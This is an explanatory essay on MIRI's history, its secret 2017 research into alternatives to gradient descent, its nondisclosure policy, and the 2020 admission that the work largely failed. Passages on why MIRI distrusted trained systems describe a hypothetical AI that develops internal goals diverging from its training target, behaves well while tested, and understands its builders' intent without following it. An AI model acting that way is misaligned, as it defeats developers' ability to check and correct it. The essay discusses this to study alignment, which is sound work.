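# MIRI's 2020 report that its undisclosed research had largely failed, and its part in the pessimism of 2021–2022

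## MIRI and its approach to AI alignment before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that has worked since about 2003 mainly on alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the aims its builders intend. In *2020 updates and strategy*, posted on 21 December 2020, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, a mostly unpublished effort dating from 2017, had "largely failed". During 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leaders said publicly that they saw no workable path to safe superhuman AI. Language models were improving fast in those years, so people disagree about how much of the pessimism came from the failed research and how much from watching AI advance. MIRI's beliefs from before 2017 are also part of the explanation.

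Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky is self-taught; Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" who never attended college. According to a history that MIRI gave in January 2024, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question and decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

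*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already described design features for a benevolent AI, but Yudkowsky became unwilling to go ahead and build one only in late 2002, by his account in the essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He looked back at his own proposals from 1997, concluded that they would have ended in disaster, and decided to stop until he knew it was safe to proceed. No new AI system prompted the change, which he credits to a better understanding of optimisation, so this is at least one early case of Yudkowsky rejecting his own plans on reasoning alone.

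From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI put most of its effort into building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking and in 2009 founded LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI. The institute also ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. It took its present name in January 2013 and made mathematical research its main work that year. Soares was executive director from 2015 to 2023.

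### Why MIRI distrusted trained systems

MIRI worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and about the smarter-than-human systems it expects to follow. Estimates of when someone will build AGI are called timelines, and MIRI's were imprecise in those years. In MIRI's research agenda of the time, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) answered the objection that such AI was "likely to be decades away" by saying that the work would help whether the AI arrived in ten years or a hundred.

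Most recent progress in AI has come from neural networks, which learn their behaviour through training rather than having engineers write it by hand. A network uses arithmetic on a long list of numbers, often millions or billions, to turn an input (such as a photograph) into an output (such as the word "cat"). Training begins with more or less random numbers. A computer measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each number would shrink the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process with more examples. This is called gradient descent. The resulting numbers do the job, but nobody chose them individually, and they have no labels explaining what each one does.

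In July 2015, MIRI objected that researchers were pushing such networks ahead without a theory of why they worked so well. It accepted trial and error for ordinary uses, but wanted much more confidence before anyone turned on a machine smarter than its makers, and it thought testing could not provide that confidence. It cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by random variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. One solution left the board's capacitors unused and instead used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features the experimenters thought relevant would not have revealed this solution.

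Another argument came from biology. Evolution, like gradient descent, is a blind search that keeps whatever scores well. It selected for reproduction and eventually produced humans, who pursue things such as food and sex that used to go along with leaving descendants. Very few people try to leave as many descendants as they can, and many use birth control. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in 2014 that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. An AI could likewise understand what its builders meant and have no motive to do it.

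By 2018 MIRI was applying the comparison directly to gradient descent. A large system trained to achieve X may develop internal targets that merely coincided with X during training. While the two coincide, the system behaves well and tests reveal nothing. They diverge when circumstances change, as sex and reproduction did for humans when contraception arrived. Detecting the difference beforehand would require reading the targets from the system's parameters, which is why opacity mattered so much to MIRI. It wrote that even after major strides in making current systems more robust, an AGI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

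The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Evolution proves that a blind search can produce minds with aims other than the search's criterion, but it is a single case and does not show how often this happens. Unlike evolution, engineers can also examine a network and change its training criterion if they foresee trouble. MIRI's 2015 post mentions that many researchers were working on tools for seeing inside networks, so the argument also needs the premise that those tools will not be good enough in time. MIRI had published its distrust of poorly understood systems by 2014 and of neural networks in particular by 2015, years before any language model could hold a conversation.

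### Agent Foundations and logical induction

MIRI responded by trying to work out what a well-understood reasoner would look like before anyone had to build one. This mathematical programme, called Agent Foundations, studied how an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world should think and decide. The name dates from July 2016, when MIRI retitled its 2014 agenda to distinguish it from a parallel one on machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the machine learning agenda.

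To choose problems, MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. In the 2015 post, Soares argued that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody could write a program to pursue a goal as simple as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. The known brute-force methods try out enormous numbers of hypotheses about the world, but they use each hypothesis only to predict what the program will observe next. That is enough to maximise a score that the program receives. To maximise diamond, however, the program has to identify the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and no one knew how to build a model that allowed this.

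Soares cited chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. The full search was far too slow to run, but practical chess programs grew out of the idea.

The programme's best-known result is logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the problem that ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about arithmetic badly, though it works well for coin tosses. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B). If φ is true, then every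 statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), and since P(1 + 1 = 2) is 1, P(φ) must be 1 too. A reasoner that follows the rules of probability theory perfectly is therefore already certain of every mathematical truth. Real reasoners, human or artificial, have limited time to calculate and so have to guess.

Their solution treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the reasoner posts prices, while a slow process produces proofs in the background. Traders may buy or sell at those prices using any strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time growing too fast as the days pass). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

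That condition has several consequences. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, with n too large for anyone to compute the digit in time. A trader who sold a share of each would take in 30 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining 20 cents on average, indefinitely. Similarly, if "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" were both priced at 70 cents, a trader who sold one share of each would collect $1.40 and owe at most $1. To rule out lasting gains like these, prices must settle near 10 cents in the first case and, in the second, eventually add up to no more than about a dollar, often long before anyone can run the program. The condition also makes a logical inductor give high probabilities to conjectures from a source whose conjectures keep turning out true, and lets it assign accurate probabilities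 to claims about its own probabilities without paradox.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition, but they called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is very inefficient, and its guarantees mostly concern the very long run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson still considered the paper a major one in *Stuff That's Happened*.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced logical induction, describes one possible application. An AI that learns what people want by watching them might see someone make a losing chess move and conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of a reasoner who cannot work out every consequence of a move, and logical induction is an idealised model of that kind. But MIRI's main purpose was what it later called deconfusion, making it possible to think about a subject without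 talking nonsense. In its 2018 account, MIRI said outright that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. The result was progress because it provided a theory of how to give reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier.

Outsiders had doubts about this kind of work before the paper appeared. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three earlier MIRI papers, one of them a forerunner of logical induction. One reviewer expected practical AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs, and another thought it unlikely that anyone would understand such systems in such a principled way. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that by default nobody would. He guessed that his real disagreement with the grant-maker's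 advisers was that he thought alignment without that understanding was harder than they did, and that basic research was more likely to change which kind of advanced AI came first.

Someone who holds the first of these beliefs and loses faith in the second has reason to despair, whatever is happening with language models. The research MIRI began in 2017, a search for an alternative to gradient descent, depended on the second being true.

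MIRI reported progress on how an ideal reasoner should think, but very little on what goals it should have. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates MIRI's progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Logical uncertainty, rated together with a neighbouring topic, received 5 for 2015, 5 for 2016 and 2 for 2017. Value specification, the problem of giving an AI good goals, received 1, 2 and 1 for the same years. Error tolerance, which covers building systems that accept correction, received 1, 1 and 2.

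### The order of events

- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind that learned partly by gradient descent, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.
- **2017:** MIRI begins its new, engineering-heavy research directions.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model, meaning a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text.
- **Mid-2020:** OpenAI releases GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger.
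- **21 December 2020:** MIRI publishes the update in which Soares says that the 2017 project has largely failed.
- **Late 2021 and 2022:** Yudkowsky calls the situation "incredibly grim", and in 2022 publishes *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

MIRI admitted the setback about half a year after GPT-3 appeared and almost two years before ChatGPT, so it is only roughly true that the setback came before strong language models. Most of the work on the 2017 directions was over by the time GPT-3 appeared, but Soares and Yudkowsky had already seen GPT-3 when they announced that they had lost hope in the project. The dates alone cannot separate GPT-3's influence on them from that of the research results.

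## The research directions of 2017 and why MIRI kept them private

The change of course first appears in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, posted on 30 April 2017. Senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive soon. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, which would draw in talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory all said they were aiming for AGI, and such groups were showing clearer signs of profitability. AlphaGo had also gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to beating the strongest. MIRI's staff were impressed by how few obstacles existing techniques had met in a game that depends so much on pattern recognition, though they did not think AlphaGo contained a large conceptual advance. They concluded that researchers might need fewer new ideas than expected to match humans at other tasks.

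MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, but on average they thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by that date. Even so, MIRI said that shorter timelines changed which research was likely to produce results in time. Progress in AI therefore influenced the 2017 directions from the start, two years before GPT-2, so the failure of that research was not wholly separate from the advance of AI.

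More funding allowed MIRI to work on a larger scale. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% came in cryptocurrency, which was booming. One anonymous donor gave $1.01 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $765,000. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million, up from $500,000 the year before. About $2.5 million of the year's total came from the December fundraiser, months after MIRI had announced its new course, so the donations explain the size of the effort better than the decision to start it.

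In the appeal for that fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said it had wanted since 2015 to run several research programmes in parallel once it could support a larger team. It had previously planned to grow slowly and stop at 13 to 17 researchers. It now planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and expected spending to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. In a footnote, MIRI warned donors that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

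MIRI also explained how the research fitted into its strategy, reasoning backwards from a good outcome. It argued that humanity would need a period free from the immediate threat of catastrophe in which to decide what to do with the future. The likeliest way to get one was to use an early AGI, restricted to a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, to develop a technology that ended the danger. The AGI's developers would have to know what problem each part of their system was working on and how the parts interacted, so someone would have to steer the field in advance towards kinds of AI that made this knowledge possible. MIRI aimed its own research at this last requirement because it did not expect that most approaches to AGI could be aligned afterwards without delays of several years. It thought other routes to a good outcome existed but were less probable.

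In April, MIRI had said that if AGI came soon, it would probably share features with present-day machine learning. MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, an advertisement from the same day, asked for people to replicate recent machine-learning papers and try out alignment ideas on such systems. Yet during 2017 MIRI cut back its machine-learning agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and the researchers on that agenda left on good terms for other projects. The directions it described in 2018 included a search for an alternative to gradient descent. The most likely explanation for these choices is that MIRI came to think machine-learning systems were too hard to align directly and preferred to try replacing their foundations, even though that was unlikely to succeed. This explanation is an inference.

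### The three themes

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), published on 22 November 2018 and written with help from several colleagues, gave the fullest public description of the research. Soares withheld the technical details but named three themes and traced the ideas to Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. Some of this work predated 2017. Fallenstein, his co-author on the 2014 agenda, had begun a predecessor of it about three years before the update, and at least one direction drew heavily on approaches that Soares had been considering in 2015.

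The most ambitious theme was the search for new low-level foundations for optimisation. Optimisation here means searching a huge range of possibilities for one that scores well, as gradient descent searches the possible settings of a network's numbers. Engineers can apply gradient descent to almost any task for which they can measure error and compute how small changes affect it, so it works for images, speech and board games. MIRI wanted an equally general method, but one "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", which would produce capable systems that their makers could understand and direct. The method would not have had to beat machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. Soares cautioned that the algorithms MIRI was studying were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

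The target was hard even with those concessions. In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Bensinger's LessWrong post linking to the announcement, Charlie Steiner wrote that any program able to recognise cats would be very complicated, whatever kind of model it used. Steiner guessed that one might at least organise the complexity by building the model from reusable units, each about the size of a human thought. Soares had already conceded that many ways of attempting the project were shallow, foolish or doomed, and claimed only that MIRI's own avenues had "a shot".

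Another theme was to work out parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". Early AI researchers wrote symbols and rules by hand, an approach now nicknamed GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". Anyone can read a rule such as "if the patient has a fever, consider an infection", but writing enough rules to handle messy everyday situations proved very hard. Neural networks handle them much better, but their processing is subsymbolic, meaning that it consists of arithmetic on numbers that have no readable meaning individually. MIRI hoped to find parts of thinking that a person could follow as thinking, without returning to GOFAI or giving up subsymbolic methods altogether.

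Soares gave no test for success at this. MIRI's 2017 strategy suggests one, since it required developers to know which problem each part of a system was solving. The theme called only for parts, so by that standard a planning method that people could read step by step would have counted as a success, even if nobody had yet built a complete mind around it.

MIRI also wanted to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment. Soares did not list these problems, but in his pitch to job applicants he gave an example of a question the work might shed light on: whether there is a watertight way to cap how much optimisation goes on inside an optimiser. The question follows from MIRI's worry that a system trained for one purpose might develop an internal search directed at another. A reliable limit on that search would restrict the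 damage. Success would presumably have meant building a small artificial setting, testing a proposed limit in it and learning why the limit held or how something got round it. MIRI was not aiming to improve robustness scores for existing AI systems.

Soares described all this as "blue sky" research that most outsiders would consider of academic interest only. He wrote that the evidence that it was working so far came mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. Many people at MIRI had ideas about which near-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not name them. He said the work was continuous with Agent Foundations, and that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably feel the same about the new research. While concentrating on the new research, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, an older Agent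 Foundations problem about how an AI could justifiably trust a successor that reasons much as it does.

### Haskell, type theory and the engineers

Across these themes, MIRI's researchers used high-level mathematical abstractions to keep track of what their programs were doing, wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell, and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

A type is a label for what kind of thing a piece of a program is, such as a whole number or a list of names. Haskell's compiler, which translates the code into a form a computer can run, first checks the labels and rejects a program that adds a number to a name. Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks, and it allows much more detailed labels. With dependent types, a programmer can declare that joining a list of m items to a list of n items must give a list of m + n items. If the code loses an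 item, it fails the check. A sufficiently detailed type can express a theorem, and a program that has that type is then a proof of the theorem.

MIRI's complaint about neural networks was that nobody could explain why they did what they did. Types appealed to MIRI because they let programmers state some facts about a program in advance and have a machine verify them. They also gave researchers quick feedback. Soares told applicants to expect questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" But passing a type check did not establish that a program was aligned, because nobody knew which property to write down for alignment.

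Soares claimed that the new work could use many more people. Previously, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, whose taste in problems had to closely match its own. The new directions seemed, roughly in Soares's words, to "give out their own guideposts", so good engineers from various backgrounds could make progress by putting in the hours. MIRI was looking for people as capable as Google's better programmers, but they did not need a doctorate or any experience in machine learning or research.

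MIRI came close to its hiring target. MIRI (2019) reported in December that it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would start in February 2020, for a total of 20. Spending had reached about $6 million a year, well above the $3.5 million it had forecast for 2019, so the 2017 directions were not short of money or staff.

Little about the work's content is public. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*, posted in March 2016, advertised for someone to implement a strongly typed programming language within that same language. This was to be a step towards theorem provers that could prove things about software containing a very similar theorem prover. The post appeared a few months after Fallenstein began the predecessor of the 2017 directions, and the subject matter overlaps, but any connection between the two is an inference.

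The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer who joined in November 2018. Kmett had popularised lenses, a tool for reaching into a large data structure and changing one part of it. His project at MIRI was a language and infrastructure to help people write very complex programs with known desirable properties. When MIRI (2018) announced the hire, it said that this project was independent of the new directions and not part of its core research. After about 16 months in the job, Kmett wrote that he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's programme, partly because some of the work needed outside feedback that secrecy would have ruled out, and that he sometimes lent a hand "behind the curtain". His hire confirms MIRI's interest in functional programming but is little evidence of what the closed projects were.

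Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2017 research directions, was only slightly more forthcoming. In a public Q&A in November 2019, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he described the job as thinking about "various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math". A month later Soares gave an example of the kind of discovery that felt like progress. The researchers might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things can rank above or below one another. The separate frameworks for those problems would then collapse into a simpler one.

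### Deconfusion

Such a discovery counted as progress because MIRI's stated goal was deconfusion, which Soares explained with the example of infinity. As a ten-year-old he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. He thought that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the age of twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a much weaker mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked hard to develop. In Georg Cantor's theory, for example, two collections are the same size if someone can pair off their members with none left over. By this test, adding eight items to an endless list leaves it the same size. Subtracting one infinity from another has no single answer, so the subtraction does not show that 8 equals 0.

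Soares's other main example came from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented a mathematical language that, in Soares's telling, put the same content into three lines, which other people could then learn and build on. Soares thought alignment research was still at Faraday's stage.

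He illustrated the confusion with game-playing programs. AlphaGo considers only positions on a Go board, so it poses no risk of taking over the world, however much computing power it has. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot require a correct picture of the universe, since ancient people reasoned well about their surroundings while believing that spirits filled the forest. Soares could not say why their mistaken thoughts should count as being about the world when a program's accurate model of a board does not, and he suspected that the question was itself muddled. He wrote that naming the alignment problem precisely would be half the battle.

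Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". The idea does explain why a group would spend years on theorems nobody could use. But it also makes progress hard to judge, because most of the evidence researchers have is that they feel less confused, and they can feel that way every week without getting any closer to a system they could build.

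### The case for nondisclosure

MIRI had been keeping more of its results private since early 2017. In its April update, it planned to keep its exploratory research private at least until late in the year and to reconsider in the autumn. By November 2018 it had adopted a policy that Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would remain internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers were then quietly discussing how to respond to possible misuse of their work, and the news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen.

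Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not trying to persuade every rational reader. He said MIRI was in a hurry and now aimed only to solve the core problems of alignment, leaving persuasion and field-building to the many others doing that work. He also believed that conceptual breakthroughs tend to come from small communities and spread quickly once the ideas are coherent. If so, MIRI would lose little by waiting until it had something clear to say.

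The next premise is that success might be dangerous, because understanding how to build alignable AI could also help people build AI faster. Soares used two analogies to show why it was hard to foresee whether it would. One was interval arithmetic. Computers round off most numbers, and the errors can accumulate. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity instead of one number. If a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root lies between about 1.37 and 1.45. The method guarantees that the true answer is within the bounds, and if anything it makes calculations slower. An alignment theory like this would make AI safer without making it more powerful, so MIRI should publish it as widely as possible.

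The other analogy was probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody can sort photographs with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that sorts them while hardly thinking about probability. Someone who worked on probability centuries ago could not have foreseen image recognition. If MIRI's ideas were similar, publishing them might bring AGI closer before anyone knew how to align it. The researchers could not tell in advance which kind of idea they had, so Soares argued for caution and possibly very long delays.

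He admitted that this danger shrinks if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have no time to affect how people build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. It is slightly odd that this part of MIRI's case for secrecy depended on the chance that AGI would come late, since MIRI had changed its research in 2017 because AGI might come sooner than it had thought.

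A further premise was that many researchers, knowing that an insight might speed up AI, avoided having insights until they had thought through the consequences, which they usually had not taken the time and effort to do. MIRI tried holding retreats at which everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, and those who attended said that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. These reports came from people who already believed in the danger, and nobody measured whether they produced better work. Still, the effect is plausible, and David Manheim commented on LessWrong that people in biosecurity have the same problem, because publicly discussing how to prevent an attack can give someone the idea for it. Another defender of the policy, commenting on the forum post *What I’ll be doing at MIRI*, stressed that it was there "to enable researchers, not to annoy them", by removing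 the pressure to decide too early whether to publish.

Soares added that outsiders were missing little. Early deconfusion work was half-formed, he said, most people who read MIRI's papers misunderstood the motive for them, and explaining them took time away from research. MIRI had changed its position on this last point. In April 2017 it had also mentioned the time that writing takes, but said that the benefits of writing and of the finished papers would often justify the time. The comparison with Faraday also does little to support the later position. Maxwell could distil Faraday's findings because he was able to read them, and if Faraday had kept them private, Maxwell would have had to work for him to do so.

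MIRI's last reason was that it could publish results later but could not take them back once they were out. By waiting, it would learn more about which results were safe to share and with whom. Soares acknowledged that delay would leave others less time to build on the results and might lead them to waste effort rediscovering them. TurnTrout, a LessWrong user and doctoral student who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit an AI's impact, understood why MIRI had chosen secrecy but thought it would be frustrating to duplicate its insights.

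MIRI itself expected secrecy to have considerable drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try working with people, which would make it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would help outside researchers less, and visitors and scientists elsewhere would be able to give it less useful criticism. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, and secrecy would cause social and administrative problems. Soares planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about the loss to outsiders, but he thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it depended less on outreach and was less short of money, so the cryptocurrency boom, which had helped fund its growth, had also helped make secrecy practical.

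He nevertheless expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably overall. A MIRI employee, replying to questions under the institute's 2025 fundraiser post, gave the simpler explanation that MIRI had closed its research for fear of accelerating progress towards superhuman AI. In 2018 the hope of working faster had been at least as prominent. The outcome of the research bears more directly on that hope than on the rest of the case for secrecy. The gain in speed had to outweigh the loss of outside criticism, which might have exposed a mistaken approach sooner.

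### How confident MIRI was

In November 2018 MIRI was hopeful. Soares wrote that when Fallenstein began the predecessor of the research, nobody had known whether her intuitions would work out. Since then one promising line of inquiry had led to another, and "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped that it might eventually make it possible to work on every basic problem in aligning an AGI that performed limited tasks. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built AGI. The document was also meant to recruit people, which is a reason to discount its tone a little, but MIRI was committing most of its growth to the project, and its leaders were spending their own time on it.

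MIRI's later reports were more restrained. *2018 in review*, published in May 2019, called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" and in line with high expectations. But it also said progress was significantly slower than MIRI would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. MIRI kept more of the year's research private than Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, had predicted. It described the results it published as interesting but not groundbreaking.

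By December 2019, Soares was saying that progress that year had been slower than expected. He felt less confused each week, but was disappointed at how much time he had spent repairing his own frameworks. He had also expected more exciting results by then. He still believed the research was on a productive track and expected such results on core alignment problems "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. A year later, MIRI reported "limited progress" on the 2017 directions, and its research leaders were already looking for more promising paths.

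## What MIRI reported in December 2020

In December 2019 MIRI still treated a slow year as normal. Soares was disappointed with the concrete results but reported "steady progress". In MIRI's fundraising post, he wrote that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and that several may then come quickly if the researchers are pushing in the right direction. MIRI was also optimistic that more researchers would mean faster progress, and it asked donors for $1 million to continue hiring.

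Another year without such results would have been consistent with that expectation, but also with a project that was making no progress. Soares had allowed for gaps of several years and gave up after one more year. MIRI reported only that senior staff had become more pessimistic after pursuing the work further. It did not name an experiment that had failed in those twelve months or a theorem that had ruled out the approach.

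MIRI may have moved away from its 2017 research directions when it did partly because it had become quicker at testing its own plans. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, wrote the update that MIRI posted on 21 December 2020, which quoted a statement from Soares about the research. According to Bourgon, many researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in quarantine groups in fairly rural places, and had found this surprisingly good for their work. They got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle important questions, and changed course more often as a result. The biggest such change was the move away from the 2017 directions. However, Bourgon was describing the benefits of the living arrangements and did not offer them as a reason for the failure.

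### Soares's statement

Soares described the project as an attempt to build practical new foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent or similar methods. This matches the most ambitious theme of 2018, the search for new low-level foundations for optimisation. He did not mention the plan to find parts of cognition that people could understand as thinking, or the experiments on specific alignment problems. Read strictly, his verdict covers only the private research he had been most excited about.

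MIRI read Soares's words more broadly. Bourgon listed all three themes immediately before reporting that senior staff had lost confidence in the approach. The summary that MIRI posted on LessWrong two days later applied Soares's words to the "new research directions" as a whole. Nobody at MIRI reported success on the other two themes either, so it is reasonable to take the admission as covering the whole effort, with the search for an alternative to gradient descent at its centre.

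Soares also explained that by "largely failed" he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts there. This definition describes their expectations and how they meant to spend their time. Both could have been wrong about the research, but they were the people who knew it best. Soares wrote that they were regrouping and looking for plans that might still work. Since they dropped the project without having a replacement ready, their hope in it must have fallen a long way.

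Soares was unsure why it had failed, and gave three candidate causes:

- **Implementation failures on MIRI's part.** The ideas may have been good and the execution poor. The researchers might, for example, have built the wrong software first or divided the work badly, in which case another team could have got further with the same theory.
- **The inherent difficulty of the domain.** The theory may have been right and the work competent, but the problem too big for a group of MIRI's size to solve in a few years.
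- **Flaws in the underlying theory.** MIRI may have been wrong about what it was looking for. Perhaps no method can be both as general as gradient descent and as easy to understand as MIRI wanted, or perhaps one exists but looks nothing like what MIRI had in mind.

The illustrations are hypothetical because Soares gave none. More than one cause could have contributed, and each calls for a different response. Poor execution is a reason to fix the mistakes and continue. If the domain was too hard, more people or time might help, but a flawed theory is a reason to stop. MIRI hedged by letting some staff look for errors in how they had approached the research, which makes most sense if the execution was at fault, and moving others to different work.

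After more than three years, the head of the project could not tell whether its theory was sound. MIRI's goal, deconfusion, offered no early test of success like the one available to a group trying to build a faster sorting algorithm.

### Too slow for the deadline

Soares explained only one reason for losing hope. He thought the research was moving too slowly, given his sense of how far off AGI might be and how hard the alignment problem was. He argued that the field has a deadline because the aim is for the first AGI systems to be built on foundations that allow people to align them. If a project is going slowly enough, he thought, its researchers do better to switch to one with "a real chance" of achieving this aim.

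Soares's argument depends on three estimates: the amount of work left, the speed of the work, and the time left before someone builds AGI. He gave no figures, but suppose the research needed another thirty years at its current pace and AGI was fifteen years away. The results would come too late even if every idea behind them was correct. If AGI were sixty years away, the same research at the same pace would be well worth continuing. Someone could reach his conclusion by revising any of the three estimates, and news about AI could influence the estimate of the time left.

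The argument also depends on there being an alternative with a better chance of finishing in time. MIRI had not identified one, so it was betting that a search would find one. That bet is sensible if the existing project was nearly hopeless, but less so if the project had a modest chance of success.

The word "failed" can describe quite different situations. Sometimes a proof refutes the idea behind a project. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which ruled out the kind of proof that David Hilbert had hoped would secure the foundations of mathematics. More often, researchers keep working but get no closer to their goal. Leaders may also abandon a project that is still making progress, because they do not expect it to produce an answer in time to be useful.

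MIRI's wording mostly fits a project that it abandoned because progress was too slow. Bourgon wrote of "slow progress", and at the end of the month MIRI told its newsletter readers that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was looking for approaches with better odds. Nobody mentioned a disproof, but Soares called slowness only "part of the reason" for the loss of hope, did not give the rest, and left open the possibility that the theory was flawed. He may have had reasons to doubt the theory and kept them private along with the research.

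The possibility that the project had stalled is harder to rule out. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called an earlier research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been a later effort than the 2017 directions. But the employee described an ambitious project that involved many people and did not work out, which fits the 2017 directions well. If the employee did mean them, "slow progress" overstated what they had achieved.

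### What MIRI did not give up

Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the research. They thought someone might rescue the projects, perhaps by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. Bourgon was concerned that rescue attempts would take time away from looking for better plans. MIRI did continue to support the 2017 programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

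The failure MIRI reported did not extend to Agent Foundations, its older mathematical programme. Bourgon named two pieces of work, both in this tradition, as MIRI's most interesting public research of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation, whereas older models assume a fixed boundary. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. MIRI made no effort to expand the Agent Foundations team, which stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022.

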